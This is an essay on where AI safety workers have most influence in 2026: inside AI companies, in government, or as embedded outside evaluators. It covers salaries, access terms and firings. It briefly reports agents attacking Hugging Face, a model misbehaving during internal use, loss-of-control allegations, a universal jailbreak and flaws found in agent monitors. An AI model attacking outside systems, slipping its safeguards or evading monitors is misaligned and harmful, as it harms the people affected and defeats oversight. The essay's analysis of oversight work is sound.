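Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made an early version of this argument in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He considered an AI company whose leaders pay little attention to the risk of misaligned AI, but where about ten employees take it very seriously. He thought those ten could substantially reduce the risk on a minimal budget if they chose their work carefully, and he wanted every major developer to have some people like them. He also expected many more worried people outside such a company than inside it, so he wanted outsiders to do research the ten could use.

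On this view, a company's first few safety staff matter most. The Bloomberg count of 373 safety staff at four companies included about 200 at OpenAI but only two or three at xAI, according to the website Mentat. One more person would barely change OpenAI's total but would greatly increase xAI's. However, people at xAI might ignore the new hire's advice, since a company that wanted safety advice would probably have hired more safety staff.

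Raising the share of a company's research that goes to safety becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. If the company's agents do the work of *A* researchers, an employee who raises the share of that work going to safety by *d* adds *Ad* researchers' worth of safety work. Suppose she raises the share from 1% to 1.2%. When the agents do the work of 100 researchers, she adds a fifth of a researcher's work, which is less than she would add by running experiments herself. When they do the work of 10,000, the same increase adds the work of 20 researchers.

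This calculation overstates the insider's contribution. If she has only a one in ten chance of persuading the company, her expected contribution falls to the equivalent of two researchers. More research by AI is also of little use if nobody can check it. And a company can agree to something and not deliver, as OpenAI did with the computing power it promised its Superalignment team.

An outside researcher with enough money for agents could match one inside a company without having to persuade anyone. The case for working inside a company therefore depends on companies having better models than outsiders can use, or running far more copies than outsiders can afford. Companies already had better models in November 2026, though nobody outside them knows how large the gap will be in a year.

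Insiders can also notice problems earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks that the company had released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to design new tests. Outsiders could hardly have found these failures, because they didn't have the model.

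### Jobs inside AI companies

In May 2026 OpenAI advertised for a researcher to study the risks of AI that improves itself, at a salary of $295,000 to $445,000. The researcher might defend models against poisoned training data, build tools for interpreting their reasoning, or run experiments on self-improving systems. According to Mint, OpenAI wanted someone "tasteful and strategic" because the job involves problems that may not exist yet. Those qualities are close to research judgement. The researcher might also track how much of the technical staff's work AI has taken over, which outsiders can learn only if the company tells them.

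IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* repeats a suggestion that OpenAI also wanted someone who could report dangers without causing panic or being ignored. The phrase "tasteful and strategic" is weak evidence for that, but anyone who takes such a job will face both risks.

Companies also need engineers who can turn a research finding into part of a product. According to MATS, this work can't be learned well outside a leading AI company. An engineer might have to make a model give fewer harmful answers without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The work takes years of software experience and good knowledge of the company's systems, so companies mostly choose people they already employ.

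Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more than any fellowship could have supplied in time. The group was larger than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had counted there in March, although much reliability and privacy work has little to do with catastrophic risk.

An outsider has a better chance of getting a research post than an implementation job, especially if she already knows how to evaluate language models. She could also join as an ordinary engineer and hope to transfer, but until then she would be improving the company's products. To get a safety-minded engineer into an implementation job, it may be easier to interest a current employee in safety. Field-builders rarely count this as recruiting, but it adds a safety worker with almost no delay for training.

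### Jobs in government

Officials see less of a company's work than its staff do, but they can make rules that apply to every company. US officials have so far relied mostly on companies' promises. In late September, leaders of six AI companies signed a White House accord agreeing to monitor their systems and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord signalled that no federal regulation was coming for now.

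Technical skill has limited effect without legal power. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An official with the power to make a final test a condition of release would have changed that, but ten more testers wouldn't have.

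Governments still need people who can run the tests, but they have trouble competing for them. Government salaries are usually far below what OpenAI advertised. Many security posts are open only to citizens, and a clearance can take months. A nonprofit may therefore be able to hire a foreign researcher long before a government could, if the government could hire her at all. Those who do join a government may leave, as several members of the institute's alignment team did for Resolution.

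Employers told MATS that direct experience of government is what governance candidates most often lack. Many technically strong applicants don't know which agencies exist, what powers they have, or how Congress works differently from the executive branch. They also need to explain technical matters to non-experts, work with people who disagree with them, and accept partial victories. MATS concluded that people learn much of this only by working in government, so placing fellows in congressional offices or agencies would prepare them far better than only having them write policy papers. The finding is based on few interviews, but it fits what most people would expect.

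If only two or three years remain, it is probably faster to teach an experienced official about AI than to teach an AI researcher how a ministry makes decisions. The official can take an evening course and use it at work the next day, while the researcher has to be hired, get a security clearance and earn colleagues' trust before she can influence decisions. A government also needs some people who understand the research in depth, but a few of them can advise many officials.

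### What the companies promised outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He wanted each leading company to give a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment during and after training (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

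These embedded evaluators, as the companies call them, hold a third kind of post, between employee and outside critic. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to about the same systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so Anthropic seems to have made some concessions.

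OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are narrower.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
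| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to freely |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run at first |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

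Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's visit will last six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of embedding evaluators. He welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge.

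None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' repost of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

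Evaluators can still be useful if they can tell the public what they weren't allowed to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential, and OpenAI agreed to it. Readers can then at least distinguish a clean result from one based on incomplete evidence.

### Whether enough people can do the evaluating

METR had 35 staff in August and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but couldn't find the people, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界 that relayed a Business Insider report. METR's top salary is higher than the salary for OpenAI's advertised post, though OpenAI can also offer valuable shares. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to pay about 140 people its top salary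 for a year if it had no other costs.

The new arrangements need people with the same rare skills. Six companies signed the White House accord. If each took in a team of six evaluators, as Anthropic has, they would need 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff. Jacob Krell, a security director at Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are too few to audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He contrasts them with the large teams of resident examiners at big banks. If each team had 30 people instead, the six companies would need 180, about a sixth of everyone McAleese counted in AI safety in 2025.

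That would be a lot of experts for so small a field, but too few jobs to employ most of the 2,000 or more people expected to finish fellowships in 2026. The numbers support recruiting people who can evaluate, but not general recruitment.

The work also involves problems that extra staff don't solve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to get results that mean much outside the specific settings in which a model was tested. If he is right, hiring a few people who could design better tests would add far more assurance than hiring 100 to run the current ones.

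Small teams have already found important problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, METR and Redwood each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI for three weeks, and they found more. The two exercises took about nine person-weeks in total, and probably did more for safety than most junior researchers do in a year.

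Some investigations need more people. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they judged in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than people. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Careful people who could read logs would have helped, even without much research experience. But OpenAI controlled access, so a funder who had trained 20 such people couldn't have sent them in.

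Requiring evaluators to be independent shrinks the pool further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The people who understand this best have often worked at an AI company and may own its shares. OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods are sensible, but they keep some qualified people out for a while. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of an evaluator's team. This gives an evaluator who hopes for another assignment a reason not to annoy the company.

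A large consultancy could supply people faster than a nonprofit. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. But the two companies already run a joint business group, and evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Safety funders can help by paying nonprofits to do evaluations, since nonprofits paid by donors can avoid this conflict.

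Laws should make demand for auditors steadier than pledges do. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California will have a registry of auditors. The registry can help companies find auditors, but it won't increase the number of qualified people. A strong programmer needs roughly a year of training to become useful, so one who starts in January 2027 would be ready at about the time the Illinois audits begin. On the fastest forecasts, AI will by then be doing much of the research being audited, which would make auditing harder but also more important.

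A company could build and use several generations of models between annual audits. An embedded evaluator could catch a problem before the next audit, so the laws strengthen the case for embedded evaluators rather than removing the need for them.

### Helping the company move faster

Someone who joins an AI company to make it safer may mostly help it move faster. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer in some ways, but it also sells better and does more useful research. If the new hire's work brings dangerous AI forward by a day, the 1,100 people in McAleese's count each lose a day of preparation, which adds up to more than four working years, or about 90 if it comes a month sooner.

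Most individual employees probably don't change the date by a day. If one of them had declined the job, the company would usually have hired someone almost as good, and rivals would have kept going. The objection is more serious for an outstanding researcher, because a company can't easily replace her ideas, but she also has the most to offer safety. Her choice of work therefore matters a great deal, and a job attacking the company's monitoring systems is easier to defend than one improving its training methods.

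In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, sought-after recruits can influence several companies before they start work.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates will name a practice only to show that they fit in. He also thinks Anthropic has encouraged its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which he considers a poor trade. Amodei's account deserves some caution because he is describing his own company's success at recruiting. The effect also depends on rivals wanting the candidate, so it does little for a typical newcomer.

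### Whether staff can change a decision

Even well-placed safety staff can be overruled. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If they are, the firings have made the remaining safety staff less useful, whatever OpenAI's reason was.

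Balesni also says that in his last week he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised access like an employee's. Nobody had a good answer, he wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. The terms OpenAI announced a month later still fell short of the promise. All three fired researchers said that such terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

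OpenAI's pause in July is good evidence that staff can get a company to act when safety also serves the company's interests. People inside OpenAI found a problem, and the company stopped using the model until it had better tests. Stopping also protected OpenAI, since an agent that misbehaves inside a company can damage that company first. The pause is therefore little guide to what a company would do if safety meant losing a lead or a large amount of revenue.

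### Whether outsiders and public pressure do more

Several of the year's biggest changes followed public pressure. 金融界 reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that his public warning took safety concerns mainstream. Amodei called for a slower pace soon afterwards, and CNBC notes that researchers had by then left his company and voiced their fears.

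That order of events doesn't prove that the departures changed Amodei's mind. He gave two other reasons: AI had begun to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Similarly, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges 80 incidents involving a loss of control, can't have prompted OpenAI's contracts with its four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* puts the lawsuit just before OpenAI announced the evaluators, but OpenAI had already said in October that it was finalising the contracts. The earlier incidents and the White House accord are more plausible causes.

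Much of this outside pressure came from current and former employees of AI companies. Coxon's warning attracted attention partly because he had worked at Anthropic, and the 1,300 signatories had authority because they still worked at the companies. A safety researcher may therefore do the most good when she leaves. But she can do that only once, and each departure leaves fewer people at the company to notice the next problem.

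METR's work on Anthropic's research shows how much access can add to outside criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that it didn't adequately support its claims about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR couldn't yet say how large the acceleration was. By November, after months of deep access, it could estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before.

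Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thinks this means Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Outsiders have a much better estimate than before, but the redactions prevent them from fully checking the reasoning that matters most for deciding what to do next. Forecasters changed their dates because of the report, but a change in how fast Anthropic trains its models would be much stronger evidence that embedded evaluators can influence a company.

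### Whether influence lasts

Someone who takes a safety job now may have little influence by the time the most important decisions are made. Companies reorganise often, and a safety team can be short-lived. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. If a safety employee has a 30% chance each year of leaving or losing her influence, her chance of still having it is 49% after two years and 17% after five. Someone who expects the crucial decisions in 2032 might do better to build expertise elsewhere and join later.

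Waiting to join an AI company is risky because trust takes time to earn, and a company that becomes more secretive as its models become more dangerous may stop hiring people whose loyalties it doubts. An evaluator like METR has one advantage over an employee, because it can replace a member of its team without losing its place inside Anthropic, whereas an employee who leaves takes most of her influence with her.

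Her influence also depends on being able to refuse. She can object to a decision and cope with the consequences if she has savings, other job offers and a right to stay in the country. If her wealth is mostly in company shares or her visa depends on her job, she has much more to lose by speaking up, even if she took AI risks seriously when she joined.
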